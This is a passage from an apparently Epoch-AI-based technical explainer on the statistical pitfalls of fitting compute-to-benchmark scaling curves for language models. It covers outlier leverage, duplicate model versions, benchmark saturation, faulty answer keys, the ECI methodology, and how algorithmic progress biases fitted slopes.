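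Denain found that models score near chance on GPQA Diamond up to about 10²⁴ FLOP and then gain around 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A straight line fitted to models spread evenly from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP averages the flat and rising parts, so it rises 6 points per tenfold increase and predicts 40% at 10²⁶. Continuing the rising part gives 49%. Either prediction could be wrong, because the rising part might be the lower half of an S-curve.

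Epoch AI compared eight curves for the growth of the best ECI score over time. It describes that growth with a curve that breaks in April 2024, after which the score rose 90% faster.

### One model that sets the slope

A model far from the others in compute pulls the fitted line towards itself. Statisticians call this pull leverage and measure it by how far the line moves at a model's compute level when that model's score changes by one point. Leverage ranges from 0 to 1, and at 1 the line passes through the model whatever its score.

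Starting from the nine models below 10²⁶, here is what happens when a researcher adds just one of the three larger ones:

| Models in the fit | ECI points per tenfold compute | Predicted ECI at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models below 10²⁶ | 23.8 | 171 |
| Nine plus Grok 3 | 10.0 | 149 |
| Nine plus GPT-4.5 | 8.8 | 147 |
| Nine plus Grok 4 | 13.6 | 155 |
| All twelve | 8.8 | 147 |

The slope of 23.8 is too steep. Over such a short range of compute, it also includes gains that came from newer training methods. Adding any one of the larger models cuts the slope by at least 40%, and the prediction at 10²⁷ varies by up to 8 points depending on which model is added.

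Grok 4 has a leverage of 0.80 in the ten-model fit. The fitted line misses its score by only 3 points, so Grok 4 would appear to confirm the trend on a chart, but a line fitted to the other nine models predicts a score 17 points too high. A close fit to the largest model in a dataset is therefore almost no evidence that the curve works at that scale.

With all twelve models, individual scores affect the slope less, but still unevenly. Raising Grok 4's score by 10 points would raise the slope by 2.7. Doing the same to GPT-5, whose log compute is near the average, would raise it by 0.3.

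### Counting one model several times

Epoch AI's table has a row for every configuration tested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears at least five times, with different limits on how long it can reason, and each row has the same compute and the same ECI. Fitting a curve to every row therefore counts that model at least five times and produces an interval that is too narrow.

Separate versions of a model are harder to handle. GPT-4 has an ECI of 125.8 in its March 2023 version and 121.7 in its June version, both with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, its March 2025 update, the reasoning model R1 and R1's update are four entries between 3.3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with scores from 133 to 142. Scoring them separately is fair because they are different products, but R1 is V3 with further post-training, so Epoch AI counted the two as one model in its projections. Any strength or weakness from V3's pretraining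 carries over to all four.

A common correction divides the number of entries by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions per base model and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.8, twenty entries from five base models with four versions each count as 20 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) = 5.9 independent models. In the evenly spread example above, the corrected half-width at 10²⁶ would be around 4.5 s, compared with 2.7 s from the formula with n = 20.

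This matters more at the frontier, where there are already few base models, but it also affects the huge leaderboard samples that Zhang and colleagues used.

### Fitting only the record-setters

Pimpale and colleagues fitted their lines only to models that no model with less compute had outscored. In Epoch AI's table, that rule would exclude eleven of the twelve models above 10²⁵ FLOP, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro outscored them with 149.7 at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Only GPT-5, which scored 150.0, would remain. The fit would contain none of the models above 10²⁶ FLOP, and GPT-5 would have very high leverage.

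Record-setters also produce a rising line when there's nothing to find. Imagine 20 models whose scores have no relation to compute and simply scatter around 130 with a standard deviation of 5. Sort them by compute and keep a running record. The first model scores 130 on average. The best of the first five will average about 136, the best of ten about 138 and the best of all 20 about 139. Every new record is by definition higher than the last, so the selected points go up steadily, and a researcher who fits only those will see a good correlation. The R² of at least 0.91 that Pimpale and colleagues got on their frontier models is partly a product of this. (There is a real trend underneath in their case, since compute also helped to predict the scores of all 38 models.)

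A line fitted to the best models is useful for estimating the highest score that developers can currently get from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI likewise uses record-setting models to track how fast the top ECI score rises over time. But the line is unsuitable for predicting the score of an ordinary new model, which will usually fall below it.

### Refitting without one model at a time

The previous section tested a line by predicting each model from a fit to the others. This leave-one-out refitting is also a cheap check for several of the problems above. Here is the result for the twelve models above 10²⁵ FLOP:

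| Model left out | Slope without it | Actual ECI minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.8 | −10.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 11.1 | +16.2 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | −7.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.2 | +9.0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.3 | +15.0 |
| Grok 3 | 9.9 | −4.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.6 | −7.5 |
| Grok 4 | 7.5 | +4.8 |

(The four models not shown have errors of 3 to 6 points, all negative.)

The slope stays between 6.8 and 11.1 whichever model is left out, so no single model determines it. It is still very uncertain. Its 95% interval in the full fit runs from about −1 to 18, so the data from these twelve models alone are consistent with compute making no difference. The typical error (RMSE) in predicting the left-out model is 8.7 points, compared with 9.7 points from guessing the average of the other eleven, so within this group compute reduces the error by only about a tenth.

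The comparable error for the eleven models from 2023 was 3.9 points. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the twelve larger models also span two and a half years instead of one, and their compute figures are much rougher. Among the twelve, the three largest have smaller errors than the rest, 5.9 points against 9.5.

That last result favors the largest models, because the line is still fitted to Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 when Grok 4 is left out. A fairer check removes all three at once, which gives the earlier line with a slope of 23.8 and overpredicts them by 17 to 24 points. Researchers should leave models out as a group when they are close together in compute or come from the same developer.

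Models with no compute figure can also provide a rough check on the line. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, has an ECI of 161. The line through all twelve models reaches 161 only at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than 90 times Grok 4's compute. Grok 4 came out nine months earlier, and at the usual growth of about fivefold a year, the largest training run would have grown by a factor of three or four in that time. OpenAI almost certainly used less than 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, so the line is too low for 2026 models, but we can't calculate by how much without knowing GPT-5.5 Pro's training compute.

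## Does benchmark saturation make compute look less informative at the top?

Many benchmarks are too easy to separate the largest models. When the best models score close to 100%, ten times the compute barely raises the score, even if the models are improving as fast as before. This saturation weakens the correlation between compute and scores at the top, but it also makes forecasts look more accurate when researchers measure forecast errors in percentage points. Combining many benchmarks into one index removes much of the distortion, although its units are partly a matter of convention.

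### Constant improvement, shrinking gains

For example, if the S-curve from the first section has a steepness of b = 1, every tenfold increase in compute adds one unit to the log-odds of a correct answer. The example starts at the compute level where a model scores 50% on a 100-question benchmark.

| Orders of magnitude above the midpoint | Score | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
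| 0 | 50% | – | – |
| 1 | 73% | 23 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 15 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 7 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 98% | 3 | 1.2 |

The last column compares each gain with the noise in the two scores, assuming that the two models' mistakes are independent. A model with a 50% chance on each question typically scores about 5 points above or below 50%, and one with a 98% chance scores about 1.4 points above or below 98%. The gain therefore shrinks faster than the noise near the ceiling. The benchmark would need almost 900 questions to separate the models at 95% and 98% as clearly as 100 questions separate those at 50% and 73%.

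Whether saturation makes compute look less informative depends on how a researcher measures success. Suppose many models are spread evenly between the 50% and 73% points on the curve, and as many between 95% and 98%, with question noise as the only source of error. Compute contributes equally to capability in both groups, but it accounts for 66% of the variation in scores among the weaker models and only 20% among the stronger ones. Yet a forecaster who knows the curve has a typical error (RMSE) of 4.8 points for the weaker models and 1.7 for the stronger ones. A researcher could therefore conclude from a chart that scaling had nearly stopped working, or from the RMSE that prediction had become easier.

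Converting scores to log-odds makes the steps equal again, but it also magnifies the noise near the ceiling. On a 100-question test, one more correct answer adds 0.04 to the log-odds at 50% and 0.7 at 98%. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to replace it with a score just below 100%, and the choice of replacement affects the results.

### The same problem at the floor

Scores on a new, hard benchmark bunch near zero, much as scores on a saturated one bunch near the maximum. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, sorted into tiers, with Tier 4 the hardest. In Epoch AI's older index data, 14 models with ECI scores from 127 to 134 all scored between 0 and 2% on Tiers 1–3. At 9 to 12 ECI points per tenfold increase in training compute, that seven-point range corresponds to a four- to sixfold difference in compute, yet the models' FrontierMath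 scores barely differed. The original GPT-4 scored near the maximum on GSM8K (92%) and near zero on a mock version of AIME (1%).

Scores near zero also give almost no information about the steepness of the curve, b. Suppose the best model solves 5% of a new 50-problem benchmark, and a model with a tenth of its compute solves none. If b = 1, the smaller model has a 1.9% chance of solving each problem and would score zero about 38% of the time. If b = 3, its chance per problem is 0.3%, and it would probably score zero. Both curves therefore fit the two scores, but for a model with ten times the compute of the best one, the curve with b = 1 predicts a score of 13% and the curve with b = 3 predicts 51%.

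Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how hard the newest benchmarks are, because most models were still on the flat bottom part of the curve.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

The real ceiling of a benchmark is below 100% if some answer keys are wrong or some tests reject correct solutions. A researcher who assumes a ceiling of 100% will then find diminishing returns that don't exist. Here is the same curve, with a fifth of the questions faulty and every model failing them:

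| Orders of magnitude above the midpoint | Score with no faulty questions | Score with a fifth faulty | Apparent gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | – |
| 1 | 73% | 58% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 88% | 70% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 95% | 76% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 0.13 |

The true gain is 1 at every step. The apparent gain is below 1 even for the smallest models and falls to an eighth for the largest, so the errors distort the measured gain most for the largest models.

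These rates of error are realistic. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports an error rate of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4 in the first version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI corrects for this by dividing scores by the highest possible score, so GPT-5's 27% on Tiers 1–3 becomes 27/57, or 47%. In log-odds, the correction adds about 0.6 to a score of 2%, 0.9 to a score of 27% and 2.0 to a score of 50%. The correction assumes that no model ever matches a faulty answer, which may be slightly too strict.

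SWE-bench Verified is harder to correct. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or about 16% of the full set of 500) had tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 97% of the maximum.

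The true ceiling could be higher, because a flawed test may still accept some solutions. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores, while the flawed tests lower them. The size of each effect can differ between models, so no single rescaling can remove both. Epoch AI rates the benchmark as flawed but still includes it in the ECI. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the institute had begun a benchmark auditing initiative.

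### From floor to ceiling in 14 months

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in little more than one year. QbitAI, a Chinese technology news site, reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43 in June 2026, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

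The two scores come from different sets of problems, but the original set's 60% ceiling explains little of the difference. Dividing the early score by that ceiling raises it only from 5% to about 8%.

GPT-5 is the highest-scoring model for which Epoch AI has a compute figure, and it came out only a month after Tier 4, so outsiders can't plot most of the rise in scores from 8% to 98% against training compute.

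### Linking easy and hard benchmarks

An index can keep measuring progress after models reach the ceiling of one test by using harder tests. The ECI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing used to compare students who took different exams.

Suppose that an easy and a hard benchmark both have a steepness of 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy one, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 88% on the easy one, which puts it two units above A, and 27% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is one unit above B's capability. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. C is therefore four units above A, although the two models took no benchmark in common. C would have scored about 98% on the easy benchmark, where the step from B to C would have looked much smaller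 than the step from A to B, even though both steps are two units on the index.

The link depends on B, and it is fragile if B has nearly saturated the easy benchmark. A three-point error in B's score, such as 98% instead of 95%, would change the estimated gap between A and C by almost one unit. The same error at 50% would change it by 0.12. An index therefore needs several benchmarks at every level of difficulty, with many models in the middle of each curve. The ECI now uses 59 benchmarks and 264 models.

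The benchmarks also differ in how wide a range of models they can separate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, the best models would go from 20% to 80% in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Only five of the twelve models above 10²⁵ FLOP in the previous section have ECI scores within ARC-AGI's 20% to 80% range.

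Before fitting the index, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It also takes each model's best score on each benchmark across all settings, such as how long the model may reason. This suits an index of what models can do at their best, but it slightly favors models tested in many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

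### How precise is an ECI score?

The table that Epoch AI published in September 2026 has a 90% interval for nearly every model:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5–157.8 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 6.5 |
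| LLaMA 7B | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 | 17.8 |

GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no intervals because Epoch AI fixes their scores at 150 and 130. This moves their uncertainty onto the other models, especially those far from these two anchors. Suppose the data are consistent with a raw gap of either 1.0 or 1.1 between the anchors, and another model is 0.6 raw units above GPT-5. The gap between the anchors always counts as 20 points, so that model's ECI would be either 162.0 or 160.9. A model 0.15 raw units below GPT-5 would get 147.0 or 147.3, a much smaller difference.

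That explains only part of the contrast between o3 and GPT-5.5 Pro, because GPT-4o is close to an anchor and still has a wide interval. The number of benchmarks on which a model scores in the informative middle range probably matters too.

For predictions from compute, a three-point interval covers about a twofold difference in training compute, and a six-point interval covers a three- to fivefold difference. Measurement error at the top is therefore large enough to hide the effect of a modest increase in compute, but it can't explain every miss. Qwen3-Max scored 16 points above the prediction from the other frontier models. Its interval is also very wide, but nearly all of it lies above the central estimate, so a more accurate measurement might well increase the miss.

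In November 2026, Epoch AI changed how it fits the index. The older method found only a single best value for each model and benchmark. The new method, introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), estimates a range of plausible values directly, which gives better-justified intervals. Each run produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit the scores, so a researcher can compare two models directly by, for example, counting the share of sets in which one beats the other.

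The revised fit includes an explicit formula for noise. A benchmark's scores scatter most for models expected to score about 50%, and less towards either end:

standard deviation = 2σ × √(p × (1 − p))

Here p is the expected score and σ is the scatter at 50%, which differs between benchmarks. At p = 0.98, the scatter is 28% as large as at the midpoint, but the curve is 8% as steep. A score near 98% therefore carries about a thirteenth as much information about a model's capability as a score near 50%. Epoch AI accordingly includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark would get no ECI until someone tested it on harder ones.

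Models that qualify keep their scores near 0% and 100% too, but the new noise model can't handle exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. In log-odds that is 6.9, while 99% would be 4.6. If a model had no other scores, choosing 99.9% instead of 99% would change its ECI by 11 points on ARC-AGI and 29 on WeirdML. A model's other scores reduce this effect, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice does affect the index. The strongest models are the most likely to have perfect scores, and their positions matter most for the question of compute.

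### What is one point worth?

Critics of combined indexes object that their units are a product of the method. Nothing in the data requires the step from 50% to 73% to equal the step from 88% to 95%. The logistic curve makes them equal by assumption. Item response theory has another standard curve, based on the normal distribution, and it gives different steps for the scores in the first table of this section:

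| Step in score | Size with the logistic curve | Size with the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| 95% to 98% | 1.00 | 0.43 |

With the logistic curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, while with the normal curve the last increase adds 30% less than the first. So the same five scores can support either constant or diminishing returns to compute. Many overlapping benchmarks reduce the problem, since most models then have some scores near the middle, where the two curves nearly agree. But the problem returns at the frontier, where few benchmarks are hard enough to produce such scores.

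The other half of the objection is that the available benchmarks may favor the newest models. People build new benchmarks to separate the current best models, and recent ones lean towards mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning. If developers are training models for the same things, the newest models' scores rise faster on the index than they would on a broader set of tests. This could explain some of the faster rise since 2024 and some of the gap between newer models and a compute curve that researchers fitted to older ones.

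Epoch AI accepts much of this. It says that the ECI scale is arbitrary and absolute values mean nothing by themselves, but that comparisons between models are meaningful and, in theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. It doesn't claim that anything else people care about rises linearly with the index. It also warns that developers can optimize for benchmarks, and cites some evidence that developers of open models do so more aggressively. Most mid-sized models with known compute are open, so if their scores are inflated, the advantage of larger closed models looks smaller than it is.

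Some evidence suggests that the index reflects more than its own assumptions. Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizons estimated by METR, a research organization. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond scores alone. The check isn't fully independent, since METR also uses a logistic curve to estimate its horizons, and its tasks are mostly about software.

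A high ECI isn't enough to determine how useful a model is. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In a test that month, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of the index, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Neither met the institute's standard for employees, according to a summary in Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*.

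Comparing only the order of the models avoids relying on the ECI's units, because stretching the scale doesn't change the order. Among the eleven mid-sized models from 2023 in the earlier fit, the model with more training compute had the higher ECI in 49 of 55 pairs (89%). Among the twelve models above 10²⁵ FLOP, it did in 48 of 65 pairs (74%), leaving out one pair with equal compute. The two groups cover similar ranges of compute, so the weaker relation among the largest models isn't just a product of the ECI's units. But the larger models' wider spread of release dates and rougher compute figures could explain it. Qwen3-Max is in eight of the 17 pairs in the wrong order, and without it the share in the right order rises to 83%.

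## How does algorithmic progress distort a curve fitted across model generations?

From one generation of models to the next, developers add training compute and improve their methods at the same time. A curve that predicts scores from compute alone therefore attributes both gains to compute. Among the largest models of each generation, the fitted slope is roughly twice what extra compute alone would produce. The error doesn't show while compute grows at its usual pace, but the curve overestimates the scores of models that are unusually large for their release date and underestimates those of models that are unusually small. Adding release date to the fit removes much of the error.

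### One slope for two causes

Suppose a model's capability depends on its compute and its release date:

capability = constant + k × ln(compute) + b × years

Here ln is the natural logarithm, k is the gain from extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the yearly gain from better methods when compute stays the same. If a researcher leaves out the date and fits the same models on compute alone, a large sample gives

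fitted slope = k + b × Cov(ln(compute), years) / Var(ln(compute))

The fraction is the covariance of compute and date divided by the variance of compute. It measures how much later, on average, a model came out for each extra unit of ln(compute). Econometricians call the second term omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if methods don't improve, or if compute and release date are uncorrelated.

Ho and colleagues estimated k = 0.168 and b = 0.297 on their capability scale. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as increasing ln(compute) by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77, or about 6. So each year developers needed only about a sixth of the compute they had needed the year before to reach the same capability.

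If compute also grows fivefold a year, roughly the pace of the leading language models since 2020, ln(compute) rises by 1.61 a year, so a one-unit rise takes 0.62 years. The fitted slope is then 0.168 + 0.297 × 0.62 = 0.35, about twice the true value. A tenfold increase in compute really adds about 9 ECI points, but the fitted line implies 19.5.

Most datasets are less extreme, because developers release small models every year alongside the large ones. If releases are spread evenly over three years and a typical model's compute is a factor of ten above or below the trend, the fraction drops from 0.62 to 0.17 and the fitted slope drops to 0.22. This slope matches the 12 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute that Ho and colleagues found across all their models. The agreement is partly luck, since the assumed spread only roughly resembles theirs.

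With that inflated slope, the estimate of algorithmic progress fell from a factor of 6 per year to between 2.7 and 3.5, depending on the models tracked. The fit used many more models, so the 95% interval around the 3.5 was only 2.6 to 4.8, but the extra data did not remove the bias.

### Which models the curve gets wrong

Suppose a model with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 128 on the ECI in 2024, that the largest models follow the fivefold trend from there, and that the true gains are those of Ho and colleagues. A researcher fits a line on compute alone to those largest models and then predicts four models released in 2024 or 2026:

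| Model | True ECI | Predicted from compute alone | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26.4 FLOP, 2026 (on the trend) | 155 | 155 | none |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, 2024 | 137 | 147 | 10 too high |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, 2026 | 142 | 128 | 14 too low |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, 2026 | 133 | 109 | 24 too low |

The first row shows why the bias is easy to overlook. As long as the largest models stay on the old path, the line predicts them perfectly, even though its slope is wrong. It misses in one direction for a large model with old methods (second row) and in the other for smaller models with new ones (last two rows). Falcon 180B and Phi-4, from the earlier equal-compute comparisons, missed in these two directions.

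The line also gives wrong predictions when the pace of scaling changes. If the compute used in the largest runs only doubles in a year, the true gain is about 10 points, but the line predicts 6. If it grows tenfold, the true gain is 16 points and the line predicts 19.5. A developer that scales faster than the trend will therefore seem to get disappointing results even if compute works as well as before, and this could easily be mistaken for compute becoming a worse predictor at large scale.

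### Adding release date to the fit

Ho and colleagues avoided the bias by estimating k and b separately. They took k from the slopes within the three Meta families, where methods stay fixed. They then subtracted k × ln(compute) from every model's capability. The remainder measures how good a model's methods were, and they tracked how it rose over time among state-of-the-art models.

The answer depends heavily on which family supplies k:

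| Family | k | b per year | Yearly fall in compute for equal capability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times (7–50) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. It attributes more of the observed progress to better methods, which raises b, and the formula then divides b by the smaller k before taking the exponential. The full range is 1 to 50 times, so the central figure of 6 is much less certain than it appears in Epoch AI's plain-language summary, which omits the interval.

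Ho and colleagues also fitted compute and date together in one ordinary regression, which gave b = 0.37 and a fall of about 20 times a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. That implies a k of only about 0.12. They trust this estimate less because compute and methods improve together, so the regression cannot easily separate their effects.

Even a rough date term can help prediction. The earlier line through eleven models from 2023 had about the right slope, because those models came out within months of each other and better methods had little chance to inflate it. But it underpredicted five later models. Adding 7.1 ECI points a year (0.297 in ECI units) from May 2023, roughly the average release date of the eleven, gives these errors:

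| Model | Actual minus predicted, compute only | Actual minus predicted, with date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +6.5 | −1.8 |
| Phi-4 | +21.5 | +10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +7.3 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.0 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +3.0 | −5.3 |

The RMSE falls from 11.5 points to 5.2. Ho and colleagues estimated the yearly gain from data that run to late 2025, so this isn't a true forecast. The largest model's error goes from the smallest to the second largest, which supports the earlier suspicion that two mistakes had cancelled out in its case. Phi-4 still has the largest error, because Microsoft's methods were well ahead of the average for their date.

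### Three, six or sixty times a year

A forecaster needs b, the yearly gain from better methods, but published estimates of it differ by a factor of 20. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the lowest well-known estimate. It collected test results for over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia text and the Penn Treebank, an older text collection. It then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to these results, modified so that each parameter and each training token counts for more every year.

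The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% interval about 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold reduction per year (1.8 to 5.3). The estimate covers only pretraining, so it leaves out gains from better post-training.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, using a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, the post identifies the first model to reach it and every later model that did so with less compute than any before it. The slope of a line through those models gives the yearly reduction in compute.

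The median saving across score levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was 57, rounded to 60 in the title. The author's overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. One pair of models gives a similar figure. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5 72B, used about a tenth of the compute and scored higher, which implies a saving of about a factor of 40 a year.

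The slopes behind these averages vary widely. At an index score of 50, the compute saving was only 2 times a year, while at 45 it was about 30,000 times a year. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less compute, so the line is implausibly steep. MIRI's post acknowledges that nobody improved methods by a factor of ten in that week.

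Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued in the comments that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B drove the result, since both are widely seen as inefficient for their compute. When the author reran the analysis without them, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and Shah withdrew that claim. He still considered the method unreliable, partly because later models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and to spend more inference compute on each answer. But he agreed that 3 times a year is too low for this kind of progress. The two then forecast the least compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model a year later. The author's forecast implied a 20-fold saving, and Shah's about 13-fold.

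Ho and colleagues had tried almost the same approach with their own index, and got savings of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10. They warn that carelessly annualizing GPT-5's fivefold saving over Grok 4, released about a month earlier, could give a saving of 5¹², or about 244 million, times a year. Estimates for image classifiers also depend on the chosen score. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, but every 0.67 months for 88%.

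The last column of the table below converts each estimate into the ECI points that a model of fixed size would gain per year, using the within-family k.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly saving in compute | ECI points a year at fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | loss after pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 4 |
| Ho and colleagues | benchmark scores of state-of-the-art models | 6 times (1–50) | 7 |
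| MIRI, median | cheapest model to match an earlier score, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 11 |
| MIRI, weighted | the same | 60 times | 17 |

The first row is the least comparable because it is based on loss rather than benchmark scores. Much of the rest of the gap comes from which developers are improving. The first developer to reach a level may have needed a very large training run. Later developers have advantages that the first developer lacked, since they know the level is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on text generated by the larger model.

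A forecaster should therefore use a smaller b for the next record-setting model than for a small model released a year later. Using 7 points a year instead of the correct 17 would underestimate a small model's score by 20 points after two years.

These figures are all uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that they rest on limited observational data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data rather than new algorithms.

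### When better developers also choose different amounts of compute

A date term assumes that every developer's methods are equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that they aren't, and that developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If a developer's lead in methods affects its choice of compute, part of that lead ends up in k even with the date in the fit:

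fitted slope = k + Cov(ln(compute), lead) / (variance of ln(compute) that release date doesn't explain)

The bias could go either way. Developers with the best methods may also have the most money, which would make k too high and the estimated progress too low. Or a developer with better methods may not need a huge training run to outperform its rivals, which would make k too low and the estimated progress too high.

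Because of the denominator, this problem is worst when compute closely follows release date. The table illustrates this, assuming true values of k = 0.168 and b = 0.297, fivefold growth in compute, and leads that are typically 2.4 ECI points. It shows the yearly saving a researcher would estimate when the true saving is sixfold, for different correlations between the leads and compute after the date trend is removed.

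| Typical distance of a model's compute from the trend | Correlation of +0.5 | Correlation of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a factor of 2 | 2 times | 74 times |
| a factor of 10 | 4 times | 10 times |

So a modest, plausible correlation could produce nearly the whole range of published estimates. Whitfill ran a similar simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. With a true rate of 45% a year, the estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5.

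Some evidence suggests that fitting a curve across model generations makes the exponent for training data too low. Controlled experiments, which hold methods fixed, put it at about 0.37, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. The study divides by this exponent to calculate its rate of progress, so Whitfill's first-pass conclusion is that the rate could be overstated by a factor of nine. The 2024 study attributes the low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset, and Whitfill acknowledges that the two results could differ for many other reasons. A correction that large would reduce the yearly saving from 2.8 times to about 1.1 times, which is hard to reconcile with the improvement in smaller models.

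### Do better methods help large models more?

So far, we have assumed that b is the same for every model size. If a new method helps large models more than small ones, it steepens the curve as well as raising it, and a date term can't correct for the steepening.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained two designs at a range of sizes: the Transformer, which is behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the standard design before 2017. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. For each design, they fitted a power law to the part of the loss that compute can reduce. The exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap between the two designs widens with scale.

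The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. At the compute levels of 2017, it needed about 77 times as much. Under the fitted exponents, the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute.

The change from Kaplan and colleagues' advice on dividing compute between model size and data to that of Hoffmann and colleagues had a similar effect. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix, following the older advice wasted a factor of about 2 at 10²¹ FLOP, 7 at 10²³ and 46 at 10²⁵. (They note that it is unclear which recipe many developers actually followed.)

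The other improvements they tested made little difference to the slope. A Transformer without four key changes made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern Transformer's. All the changes they tested at small scale, including the switch from LSTMs, together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

Extrapolating to 2023 compute levels, the researchers estimate a total saving of about 3,360 times since the LSTM. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of this on a log scale. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated a saving of 22,000 times.

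A date term fits such data badly even when the errors look small. Take two invented generations of models, two years apart:

| Training compute (FLOP) | 2023 methods | 2025 methods | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 110 | 120 | 10 |
| 10²⁶ | 128 | 146 | 18 |

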